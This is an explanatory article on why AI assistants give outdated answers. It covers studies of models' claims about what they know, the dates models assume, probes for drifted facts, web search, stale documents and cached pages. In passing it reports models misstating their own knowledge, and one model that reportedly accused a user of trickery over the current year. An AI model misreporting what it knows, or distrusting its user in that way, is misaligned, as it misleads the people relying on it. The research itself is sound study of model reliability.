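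The hardest problem is that the model isn't given a value for λ. Four years may be a fair average for officeholders in general, but some ministers last a few months and some monarchs reign for decades. Suppose an office changes hands either every ten years (λ = 0.1) or every two and a half (λ = 0.4), with equal probability. After 18 months, the model's confidence should be 84% at the slower rate and 54% at the faster one. If it could be either, the model's confidence should be 69%, slightly more than the 67% given by the average rate of 0.25. The difference grows with time. After ten years, 19% of such officeholders would still be in place, against 8% at the average rate, because almost all of those remaining hold the slow-changing offices.

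Related facts also tend to change together. For a cabinet of 20 ministers and a rate of 0.25, the formula gives about six new names after 18 months. The real number may be two or three if the government has survived, or all 20 if it has fallen. An assistant that is 67% sure of each name could be right on average across many countries and still give one user a completely outdated cabinet.

Finally, people may ask about a fact because they have reason to think it has changed. Someone may ask who runs a ministry because they have just heard that the minister resigned, and a traveller may ask about a fee because a friend paid more than expected. The facts people ask about have therefore probably changed more often than others of their kind, so even a well-chosen λ would leave the assistant too confident.

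## Can a model tell that its answer is out of date?

An assistant can warn a traveller that a visa fee may be out of date only if the system contains some signal of this. Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' statements about their own knowledge and in their internal activity as they produce answers.

### What models claim to know

People who test whether AI can forecast markets need to know which outcomes a model has already seen, and one shortcut is to ask the model. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut on 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. The facts were month-end share prices of 50 large companies, the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, and monthly economic figures such as inflation.

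For each fact, the model had to pick the right value from a short list. Numerical questions offered four values, spaced about one typical monthly change apart. A separate prompt listed every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value", so each choice gave both an answer and a claim about whether the model knew it.

A model can often get such questions right by repeating last month's figure. The researchers therefore measured knowledge on 1,340 controlled facts, consisting of the 1,007 numerical facts for which repeating that figure gives a wrong answer and all 333 interest rate decisions. Because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, the researchers gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight in the score. Guessing would score about 27%.

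| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The top three models understated what they knew, while Llama and especially the two small Qwen models overstated it. However, the first two columns cover different sets of facts, because the researchers counted claims over all 2,226 facts, not just the controlled ones. Their breakdown by period implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts and Llama about 52%. So on the controlled facts, GPT-5 understated its knowledge by less than the table suggests, and Llama overstated its knowledge by more.

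Models' claims about what they know are somewhat informative, since every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know. But GPT-5 was also right about 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" $55.51, which was exactly right. The gap between what GPT-5 got right and what it claimed to know was widest for share prices, where it got 59% right but claimed to know only 5%.

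A model that under-reports what it knows gives users needless warnings, and one that over-claims leaves out warnings they need. Most of these models disclaimed facts from after their knowledge ended, which Qian and colleagues place at the last quarter when a model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level. After that point, GPT-5 disclaimed every fact, GPT-4o 97% and DeepSeek 96%, but Llama only 78%. Llama's knowledge ended in mid-2021 by this measure, but it kept claiming to know facts from up to early 2023, seven quarters later. The gap was at most one quarter for the other three models, although GPT-4o's grew to six quarters under a lower threshold.

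All four of the larger models are at least a generation old. The test also leaves out the traveller's problem, which is finding out what the visa costs now. Each question names a month, so the answer is fixed, as with inflation in June 2023. A model could judge perfectly which facts about past months it knows and still give last year's fee as today's. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of where models' knowledge ends, describes a model that based health guidance on outdated, less protective thresholds without any sign of doubt.

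### What date a model assumes

A model needs to know today's date to allow for the age of its knowledge. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure what year models assume it is. The researchers asked models directly, and they also gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the next verb. A model that predicts "was" is treating 1960 as the past. The researchers took the implied present to be the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" together were more probable than "was" and "were".

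For models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a date within a year of the end of the training data. Without a date in the prompt, a model answers as if its training had just ended. This sets the elapsed time in the previous section's ageing formula to zero, which gives no reason to lower the model's confidence.

Telling a model the year only partly fixes this. The researchers trained a small model with prompts that stated the current year, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. It repeated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched the year in only 1.7% of cases. Tenses also lagged in larger models. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, but its tenses matched for 53% of the years. This wide range of years is a much harsher test than telling a model that 18 months have passed, but the results show that a model can repeat a date without adjusting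 everything that depends on it.

Qian and colleagues found something similar when they added an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023" and asked for June's figures. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The prompt also told the model to answer as it would on that date, so the drop in claimed knowledge was partly the model following instructions.

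Assistants in everyday use often receive the date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left GPT-5.1's system prompt empty and found that the model still had the current date, because OpenAI's servers add it. Whether an open model receives the correct date depends on the software that assembles the prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2's standard template defaults to July 26, 2024 when used with an older version of a common software library. An assistant with that set-up would measure the age of its knowledge from the wrong day.

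A date can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and changed only the date in the prompt, using every day of 2024. Accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates, and no date was consistently better. Comparing the best and worst dates exaggerates the usual variation, but the result suggests that models respond to a date partly as they would to any change of wording.

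A model's output may also reject the date it is given. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Gemini 3 with no internet connection and training data only through 2024. Its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery until it could look up current information. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer describes asking the model to edit an article about recent events. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model's reasoning treated the article as "a purely fictional scenario". *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes similar reasoning about 2026, including the possibility that the system clock was wrong. These are anecdotes about one family of models, and Google has since released Gemini 4.

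### Which facts are likely to change

Even a model that knows today's date has to tell facts that change, such as visa fees, from facts that don't, such as mountain heights. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on this in seven languages, using questions that people had put to an AI chat assistant. Linguists had labelled whether each answer changes over time, and the models had to make the same judgement. The researchers scored them with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result. Random guessing scored 0.637, GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, and Llama 3.1 70B scored highest of the 12 at 0.875. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this one task reached 0.906.

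When asked directly, a good model from 2024 or 2025 could usually tell that an answer was likely to change. Its confidence in an ordinary answer was a much weaker sign of this. In 11 open models, two standard measures of uncertainty, based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, correlated with the linguists' labels at only 0.17 to 0.35. An assistant that hedges only when its word probabilities are low will therefore state many changeable facts without a warning.

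### A probe for facts that have changed

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for a better signal inside the model. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

The researchers needed facts with a known history, so they took 1,342 from Wikidata, a public database that records when people and organisations held a role. The facts covered heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners. From these they wrote 3,511 questions, each about a specific year between 2010 and 2026, and asked six open models to answer them.

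They call a fact *drifted* for a given model if

a(τ) ≠ a(now),

where a(t) is the recorded answer at time t, τ is the model's cutoff, and "now" is April 27, 2026, the date of their copy of Wikidata. The same fact can be drifted for one model and not for another with a later cutoff. The label doesn't depend on what the model answers, so a model can give a correct answer about a drifted fact, for instance when the question concerns an earlier year.

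Combining the label with the model's answer gives five categories. The examples come from Llama-2, whose cutoff the researchers set at September 2022.

| Category | Drifted? | What the model answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Bank of England chair in 2014: Carney, which is right |
| Anachronism | No | A holder whose time ended before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba, but it was Sharp |
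| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder whose time ended before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel, but it was Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf, but it was Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that matches no recorded holder | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić, but it was Jelavić |

To train the probe, the researchers ran each question through a model and saved the activations at the point where the answer begins. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

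P(drifted) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities match the drift labels as closely as possible, with a penalty that keeps most weights near zero. The model itself doesn't change. The researchers trained on 80% of the facts and tested on the other 20%, keeping all questions about a fact in the same group so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising a fact's label. They used only the training facts to choose the layer and the size of the penalty.

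Most questions about drifted facts concern years after the model's cutoff, so a probe could score well just by detecting "2025" in the question. To prevent this, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after the model's cutoff year. AUROC, which here measures how well the probe separates drifted facts from unchanged ones, fell by 0.09 on average, from 0.94–0.98 with all years included to 0.80–0.93. The researchers treat the lower figures as the main result.

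The year may still give the probe some clue, because Llama-2's questions still range from 2023 to 2026. But when the researchers deleted date words, AUROC only fell from 0.919 to 0.881, so the probe can't depend mainly on the year.

### Why confidence misses old answers

On the same questions, methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. One of them, semantic entropy, checks whether the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. A model that has firmly learned an old coach's name gives it every time, so the method rates the answer as reliable. Another method flags answers when the model's word probabilities are unusually spread out. When set to flag the most uncertain fifth, it missed 55% of the stale-recall answers. The models were more confident in 31% of those answers than in a typical correct one.

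The researchers also trained probes for correctness and uncertainty and compared them with the drift probe. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. In all six models, the drift direction was nearly perpendicular to the other two. Its cosines with them were at most 0.09 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

Nearly perpendicular probe directions are weak evidence that the probes measure different things, because two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The correctness and uncertainty probes had cosines of at most 0.15 with each other, yet their scores had correlations of up to 0.40 in absolute value. The drift probe's scores are stronger evidence, since their correlations were at most 0.12 in absolute value with correctness scores and 0.20 with uncertainty scores.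 Removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retraining the drift probe changed its AUROC by no more than 0.002. The usual confidence signals therefore contain little of what the drift probe measures.

A companion probe separates stale-recall answers from confabulations, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. It could help an assistant choose the right warning, since "this may be out of date" suits a former coach's name but not an invented one. The evidence is thin for some models, such as Qwen-2.5, which gave only 18 stale-recall answers. The probe may also be partly detecting how well known the subject is, because training data contains far more about Paris Saint-Germain's former coaches than about NK Lokomotiva's.

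Elbadry and colleagues then simulated an assistant that can look up only 20% of its answers. Looking up the answers with the highest drift scores caught 63% of the stale facts, while looking up those whose first word was most uncertain caught 45%. Choosing answers with a version of the ageing formula, 1 − exp(−ρt), caught 49%, where t is the time since the cutoff and ρ is how often that fact had changed before the cutoff. Choosing at random would catch 20%.

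The gain in overall accuracy was smaller. When the drift probe was used to choose what to look up, 76.5% of final answers were correct, compared with 73.0% using first-word uncertainty and 71.7% using random checks. Every lookup in the simulation returned the right answer, which a real search won't always do, and 37% of the stale facts still went unchecked.

### What the probe could be reading

A model can't have read about a change that happened after its training data ends, so the probe must be picking up something that makes a later change likely. For instance, articles written before September 2022 would have mentioned that Tom Wolf's term as governor was due to end in January 2023. One simple possibility is that the probe detects only how changeable a kind of fact is, and nothing about the particular fact.

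Models represent whether a fact can change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained probes on models' internal representations to distinguish changeable facts, such as which team a footballer plays for, from unchangeable ones, such as a birthplace. The probes were right 74% to 89% of the time on kinds of fact that weren't in their training data. A classifier given only the wording of the questions was right 60% to 64% of the time.

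But changeability alone doesn't explain the drift results. All four kinds of fact in the main test are changeable, and the probe still separated drifted from unchanged facts within each kind. For head coaches, for example, its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the formula that uses each fact's past rate of change. Over all facts with at least one change before the cutoff, the probe scored 0.905 and the formula 0.709. The probe also scored 0.777 on facts that had never changed before the cutoff, which the formula can't rank.

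The researchers also gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. A fixed property of the question, such as how changeable the fact is, can't explain that difference. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each model, using labels for that model's cutoff, so part of the difference could come from the labels. Some pairs shared as many as 985 questions, far more than a 20% test set would hold, so the comparison may also include facts used to train the probes.

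The probe most likely combines changeability with clues about the particular fact. Consistent with this, it works best where the training text contains the most information about when things changed. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often each fact's holders appeared near a date or a word like "former" in a large public collection of training text. AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest.

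Even a probe that detected only how changeable a fact is would be useful. The traveller needs a warning because visa fees often change, whether or not this one has. With only that probe, the assistant could say "fees like this often change", but it would give the same warning for every fee. To say "this fee has probably changed", it would need evidence about that fee. Even then, AUROC measures only ranking, so developers would still have to decide how high a score should trigger a warning.

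The probe also doesn't flag anachronisms, which are answers that were already out of date at the cutoff. On every model, it gave them negative scores, meaning "not drifted". That label is correct because the facts hadn't changed since the cutoff, but the user still gets an outdated name. Old copies of web pages in new training data could easily cause such errors. Across the six models, 1,903 answers were anachronisms and 850 named a former holder of a drifted fact, although these counts include questions about past years. If a consulate raised its fee a year before the cutoff and the model learned the earlier fee, even a perfect drift probe would not flag the answer.

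### How far the result extends

The six models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants, and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They had also learned little about the subject. Depending on the model, 46% to 76% of answers fell into a leftover category for apparently invented answers about unchanged facts. A leading model in late 2026 would have learned many more of the names and might make different kinds of mistakes.

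To test whether the signal carries over to new subjects, the researchers extended the data to 18 kinds of fact. Probes trained on 17 kinds and tested on the one left out had an average AUROC of 0.82. Training on the original four and testing on the 14 new ones gave an average of 0.79. This is reasonable transfer, but every answer was a person, an organisation or a title, so the results don't show whether a probe would work for a visa fee, a drug dose or a tax threshold.

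An uncertain cutoff seems to be less of a problem. When the researchers assumed each cutoff could be off by up to a year in either direction, and dropped the training facts whose labels became ambiguous as a result, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.84.

### A signal the model may not use

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it when it answers. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that their models store a sign that an answer is outdated but don't use it. To test this, they computed a new direction by subtracting the average activations behind correct answers from those behind stale-recall answers. Removing this direction changed none of Llama-2's 300 test answers and at most 9% of answers in three other models. Adding it in Llama-2 lowered the outdated name's score by 3.50 on the model's internal scale but raised the current name's by only 0.03,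 so it weakened the old answer without supplying the new one.

This new direction is almost perpendicular to the one the drift probe reads, and it also shifted correct answers and invented ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone removed the drift signal itself. The study does show that the models often gave outdated names confidently while the probe could flag them.

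A developer could run a probe alongside the assistant and use a high score to trigger a web search or add a warning. This requires access to the model's activations, which a travel company using Claude through the API doesn't have. The company could instead ask the model separately whether visa fees tend to change, and compare the current date with the model's training cutoff. That would give the traveller a sensible warning about fees in general, but it wouldn't identify which fees had changed.

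## Does searching the web keep an answer current?

A web search can add facts from after an assistant's training to its answer, but only if several steps work. Suppose a consulate raised its visa fee from $60 to $80 in October 2026, and an assistant learned the old fee in training. To give the new fee, the assistant has to look it up, the search has to find a page that lists $80, the software has to supply the current version of that page, and the model has to use the fee on the page instead of the one from training. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the user gets the right fee about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

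### Deciding what to look up

A request to plan a week's trip for under $1,000 may depend on the visa fee without mentioning it, so what to search for is less obvious than when a user asks "What does the visa cost?" *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) measured how much this difference matters in eight models with web search.

The study used 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office listed in Wikidata, all between February and June 2026 and after the models' reported cutoffs. For each event, a language model wrote two kinds of question. One asked directly about the change, for example whether the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on March 5, was alive. The other assumed nothing had changed, for example by asking which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a new book on programming languages. A model that assumes Hoare is alive is likely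 to suggest him.

For each model, the researchers kept only the requests where it recommended the person in all three trial answers with search off. They then turned search on and counted an answer as correct if it no longer recommended that person. Each model was given up to 200 requests about deaths and 200 about offices. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, at a high reasoning setting, for the six models that came with their developer's own search tool.

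| Model | Death, asked directly | Death, presupposed alive | Office, asked directly | Office, presupposed held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 96.0 | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 | 64.5 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 34.5 | 89.6 | 72.2 |

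The median gap between the two kinds of question was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15.0 for offices. At a low reasoning setting, the gaps were 40.5 and 18.7 points.

The models could find the news but often didn't look for it. The researchers gave every model the same search tool and logged its queries. The instructions stated the date and the model's cutoff, and told it to search before answering anything that might be time-sensitive. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of the requests about deaths at the low setting and 23% at the high one. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time at either setting. GPT-5.4 improved from 35.5% at the low setting to 94.5% at the high one, where it ran a median of 16 queries per request about a death. In 13 of 15 set-ups, at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths occurred when the model had not searched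 or had searched only for other things.

An assistant can look up hotels and trains for an itinerary but recall the museums from training. In an example from Phukan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search enabled, recommended an afternoon at the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. The same model found the closure when asked directly whether the museum was open. Labeling a partly searched itinerary "searched the web" would be accurate but would wrongly suggest that the assistant had checked every stop.

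The researchers deliberately chose people whom each model was almost certain to name, so the failure rates don't apply to requests in general. The scoring is lenient, since an answer passes if it omits Hoare but suggests somebody else who has died. The leading developers have all released newer models since, and GPT-5.4's results suggest that a model with enough time to reason can avoid most of these errors.

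Models did better on offices, probably because they treat an officeholder as something that changes. Phukan and colleagues note that the rate of change is a poor guide on its own, because a death is rare but ruins any recommendation that depends on the person being alive. Small risks also add up. Under the ageing formula, if an assistant recommends five elderly people who each have an 8% yearly risk of dying, the chance that at least one has died six months after its cutoff is 1 − exp(−5 × 0.08 × 0.5), or about 18%. Checking all five is worthwhile, but an assistant can't check every assumption behind every answer. If one of the five has died, it also has to find and check a replacement.

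### Finding a page that still applies

When an assistant does search, it may find a page that was right when written but is now out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which an official source replaced one answer with another: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies.

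The medical cases show why search is attractive. Without any documents, Claude Opus 4.5 got 87% of the 87 recent reversals right, compared with all 33 in a separate set of long-settled ones. GPT-4o got 76% of the recent reversals and all of the long-settled ones right. The recent questions may also be harder, so age may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers gave six open models a document with the current recommendation and told them to follow it, each model got at least 86 of the 87 right.

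Outdated documents did a lot of damage. The researchers wanted to count only the errors that retrieval caused, so they first found the questions that a model answered correctly with no document. They then supplied an outdated one and calculated

P = (right answers that became wrong) ÷ (answers that were right without a document).

With neutral wording, Qwen2.5-7B changed 19 of 51 correct medical answers (37%) to wrong ones, and Llama-3.1-8B changed 16 of 53 (30%). When the researchers added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. In each model, the instruction turned 19 more answers wrong and corrected none of the earlier errors.

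Businesses often give their assistants instructions like this to keep them from making things up. A travel company might save consulate pages in a folder and tell its assistant to answer only from them. That would keep the assistant from inventing a fee, but it would also make it repeat the folder's old $60 fee even after the model had learned about the increase.

Larger models weren't reliably safer. When instructed to follow an outdated document, Llama-3.1-70B abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers and Qwen2.5-72B abandoned 85%. Rates across the four open models were lower in law (20% to 62%), platform policy (41% to 54%) and software (17% to 35%). GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing a single outdated document. The prompt's wording roughly doubled the rate for the small models, so the GPT-5.5 result isn't an estimate of its error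 rate in ordinary searches.

Each "document" was also just one line, with a year and the old recommendation derived from an official source. A real page might carry a banner saying it is out of date, and a real search usually returns several pages that can contradict each other. But a full official page with reasons and references could be more persuasive than one line. The study shows that models often give up correct answers for outdated ones, but the rate in normal use could be higher or lower.

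### When searching makes answers worse

These results imply a trade-off. Let *a* be a model's accuracy from memory, *s* the share of searches that return an outdated page, and *f* the share of right answers that an outdated page overturns. Suppose also that a current page always produces the right answer and that an outdated one never corrects a wrong answer. Accuracy with search is then

(1 − s) + s·a(1 − f),

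and this is better than memory alone only if

s < (1 − a) / (1 − a(1 − f)).

The more accurate a model is from memory, the fewer outdated pages it takes for searching to make its answers worse on average. Qwen2.5-7B answered 61% of the recent medical questions correctly from memory, and outdated documents overturned 37% of its right answers under neutral wording. For that model, searching would help on average unless more than 63% of searches returned an outdated page. For a model that was right 95% of the time, the limit would be 12% at the same overturn rate, and about 6% at GPT-5.5's overturn rate of 89%.

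The loss can only occur when the model has already learned about the change. If the consulate raised the fee after training ended, *a* is zero for that question, and an outdated page gives the traveller the same wrong fee the model would have given from memory. Search helps most with changes after the cutoff. For changes shortly before it, the assistant should compare the page with what it remembers.

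### Why a date isn't enough

An assistant could try to spot outdated pages by their dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. They kept the document, the question and the two possible answers the same, and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. On one date the recommendation was still in force, and on the other something had replaced it. Their score was

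G = (share choosing the old answer while it was valid) − (share choosing it afterwards).

A model that ignored the date would score 0, and one that always switched at the right time would score 1. Two further versions of the prompt specified when the recommendation stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
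|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, the two large models made the required switch in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases. Once the prompt stated the end date, they switched in 47 to 50.

Models do poorly with dates alone partly because a date doesn't show whether a document has been replaced. A guideline from 2019 may still be in force in 2026, and to tell whether it is, a model has to recall or find any replacement. An explicit end date reduces the task to comparing two dates, which a large model can do, but most web pages don't include one.

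The smaller models also had trouble judging a document's status. When asked to classify each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated ones superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. A warning based on those labels would wrongly flag almost half of the current advice. Models sometimes labelled a document superseded or uncertain and then followed it anyway.

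### Choosing between old and new pages

The problem should be easier if a search returns both the old and new versions, because the model can use the newer one. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 10,000 questions from HoH, their collection of changed Wikipedia facts. They gave each model the current date and each passage's last-modified date, and told it to prioritise the most current information.

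With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and gave no clear answer to the rest. After the researchers added one outdated passage, it answered 81% correctly and 15% wrongly. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. Irrelevant passages did far less harm. Even with six of them, Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of questions correctly.

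The order of the passages also affected accuracy. Given one current and one outdated passage, Llama-70B was right 90% of the time when the current one came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen-7B did better with the current passage last (70%) than first (42%). The prompt included the same dates each time, so both models were relying partly on position. A developer who sorted pages by date to help one model could therefore make another less accurate.

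Another option is to remove outdated pages before the model sees them. Ouyang and colleagues built a small search engine over old and current versions of the articles. Its top five results included a current version for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When the researchers lowered the ranking of older documents, outdated versions appeared for 50% of questions, but current versions also fell, to 70%. Old pages can still be correct, so penalising age also removes good pages.

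Ahmed and colleagues got a modest benefit from a similar method, which re-ranked three documents by relevance and date. Only one of the three was current. Re-ranking reduced the share of right answers that turned wrong by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. It helped little when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could move an outdated document to the top.

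HoH's old pages were earlier versions of the same Wikipedia articles, so they resembled the current ones unusually closely. Most of the models in both studies are also old. GPT-5.5's losses are the main sign that the problem hasn't disappeared, and no comparable test covers the newest models from late 2026.

### Getting an old copy of the right page

Even if the assistant picks the consulate's own page, the model may receive an old copy. Search services store copies of pages so that they don't have to download them for every question. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects answers. They set up websites with unguessable codes on the pages and asked AI services to report the codes. Then they changed a page and asked again. The code in the answer showed which version the service had used, and the website's log showed whether it had downloaded the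 page again.

OpenAI's service, tested through its API with a small model, used its stored copy of a page for about 30 minutes. After that, it downloaded the new version when asked, but in about 60% of these follow-up questions it still answered from the old version, seconds after fetching the new one. Anthropic's service never did this, and xAI's did it in 2% of the follow-ups in a related test, where a page that had returned an error started working again.

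Chen and colleagues guess that OpenAI's tool may answer from the copy it already has and use the download only to refresh that copy for the next question. The outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones, which is consistent with the model having read no new page. The website also received one request about three seconds into each question, whether the answer used the old or new version of the page.

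The other two services kept using a stored copy for a day or more without downloading the page again. All three shared copies between customers, so a traveller asking about a page for the first time could get a copy saved for somebody else. From mid-October, Anthropic's service usually re-downloaded pages that prohibited storage, but the other two ignored the prohibition.

To measure the delay on public sites, the researchers asked the services for numbers that only go up, such as the count of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. Google's answers were typically almost current, while OpenAI's were about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Some answers were much older. For one US government page that changes every minute and prohibits storing copies, Anthropic's service usually answered from a copy more than ten days old.

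For most facts, a delay of hours is harmless. If visa fees last three years on average, the chance that a fee changed in the past day is about 1 in 1,100. Relying on a page from 2023 is a much bigger risk. But the delay matters for exchange rates, border closures and anything else that changes within the day, and for any fact that has just changed. A traveller who hears that the fee went up this morning could ask an assistant to check the consulate's page and be told confidently that it didn't.

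Users can't see that this has happened, and in most cases developers can't either. Of the services tested, only Anthropic's API reported to the developer when it had retrieved a page. A link to the page doesn't help much, since a user who opens it sees the live version.

### Which date to report

A web page can have separate dates for when it was posted, when it was last edited and when a search service saved a copy. Suppose a consulate posted a page listing a $60 fee in March 2021, then raised the fee on October 1, 2026, but forgot to update the page. Last week it changed a phone number on the page, and yesterday a search service saved a copy. An assistant could describe the $60 figure as five years old, a week old or a day old, but none of these dates would show that the fee had changed.

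Search engines' dates can also be wrong in the other direction, when a page that seems old contains newer information. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested an AI forecaster on past events and tried to keep it from seeing anything from after the date of each forecast. Murphy restricted searches by date and used a language model to remove results that gave away later events, but a second model still flagged later information in 1.5% of the remaining results. Murphy warns that date filters don't guarantee that later information stays out.

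A page can contain information newer than its recorded date, probably because publishers edit pages without changing the date that a search engine records. When a forecaster is tested on past events, such a page can reveal the outcome. When an assistant helping a traveller accepts only pages dated 2026, it might reject a page dated 2021 that the consulate corrected last month.

The model may also never receive a page's date. Many websites put publication and modification dates in JSON-LD, a block of data that browsers don't display. Chen and colleagues planted codes in JSON-LD blocks, and none of the three services reported them. The services also couldn't read text that a page adds by running a script, so a fee table or "last updated" line loaded this way would be missing from the model's copy.

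The most useful date is one attached to the fact itself, such as "$80 from October 1, 2026". Ahmed and colleagues recommend that retrieval systems record when a piece of advice takes effect, when it ends and what replaces it. Official publishers of laws and medical guidelines could supply much of this, but publishers of ordinary pages rarely know an end date in advance. Until more pages carry such dates, an assistant should say "the consulate's page listed $60 when I checked today" rather than "$60 as of today", which would claim too much. It should add that the page doesn't show when the fee took effect.

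### Weighing the page against memory

Even if the page is available and the copy is current, it may contradict what the model learned in training. The model then has to choose which to rely on. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this choice sensibly, in almost 670,000 trials with 13 models.

They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, then told it that a named news website gave a certain figure and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 websites varied in popularity and, separately, in reliability, which was based on a combination of published ratings.

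The first measure, *source discernment*, is the rank correlation between a website's reliability and how far the model moved its answer. It would be 1 if models always moved further for more reliable websites and 0 if reliability made no difference. The second, *truth discernment*, is the correlation between how far the model moved and how much the new figure would improve its answer:

I = |first answer − truth| − |new figure − truth|.

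Suppose the truth is 54 and the model first answers 50, an error of 4. A source that gives 53 has an error of 1, so I = 4 − 1 = 3, and the model should move towards it. A source that gives 40 has an error of 14, so I = 4 − 14 = −10, and the model should not move towards it.

Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for every model, so a source's reliability had almost no influence. Its popularity had slightly more influence, with an overall correlation of 0.07 against 0.03 for reliability. Truth discernment ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Newer and larger models generally had better truth discernment, but not better source discernment. They were also better at keeping a correct answer when a website gave a false one. GPT-5 did so 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

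The models had more information about the websites than they used. When told to rate each website before answering, they gave ratings that correlated with the published ones at 0.41. The same instruction raised source discernment to 0.089. The models' movement was much more closely related to their own ratings, at 0.46, though the relationship was still far from perfect. A developer could therefore get some improvement just by telling an assistant to judge each source before using it.

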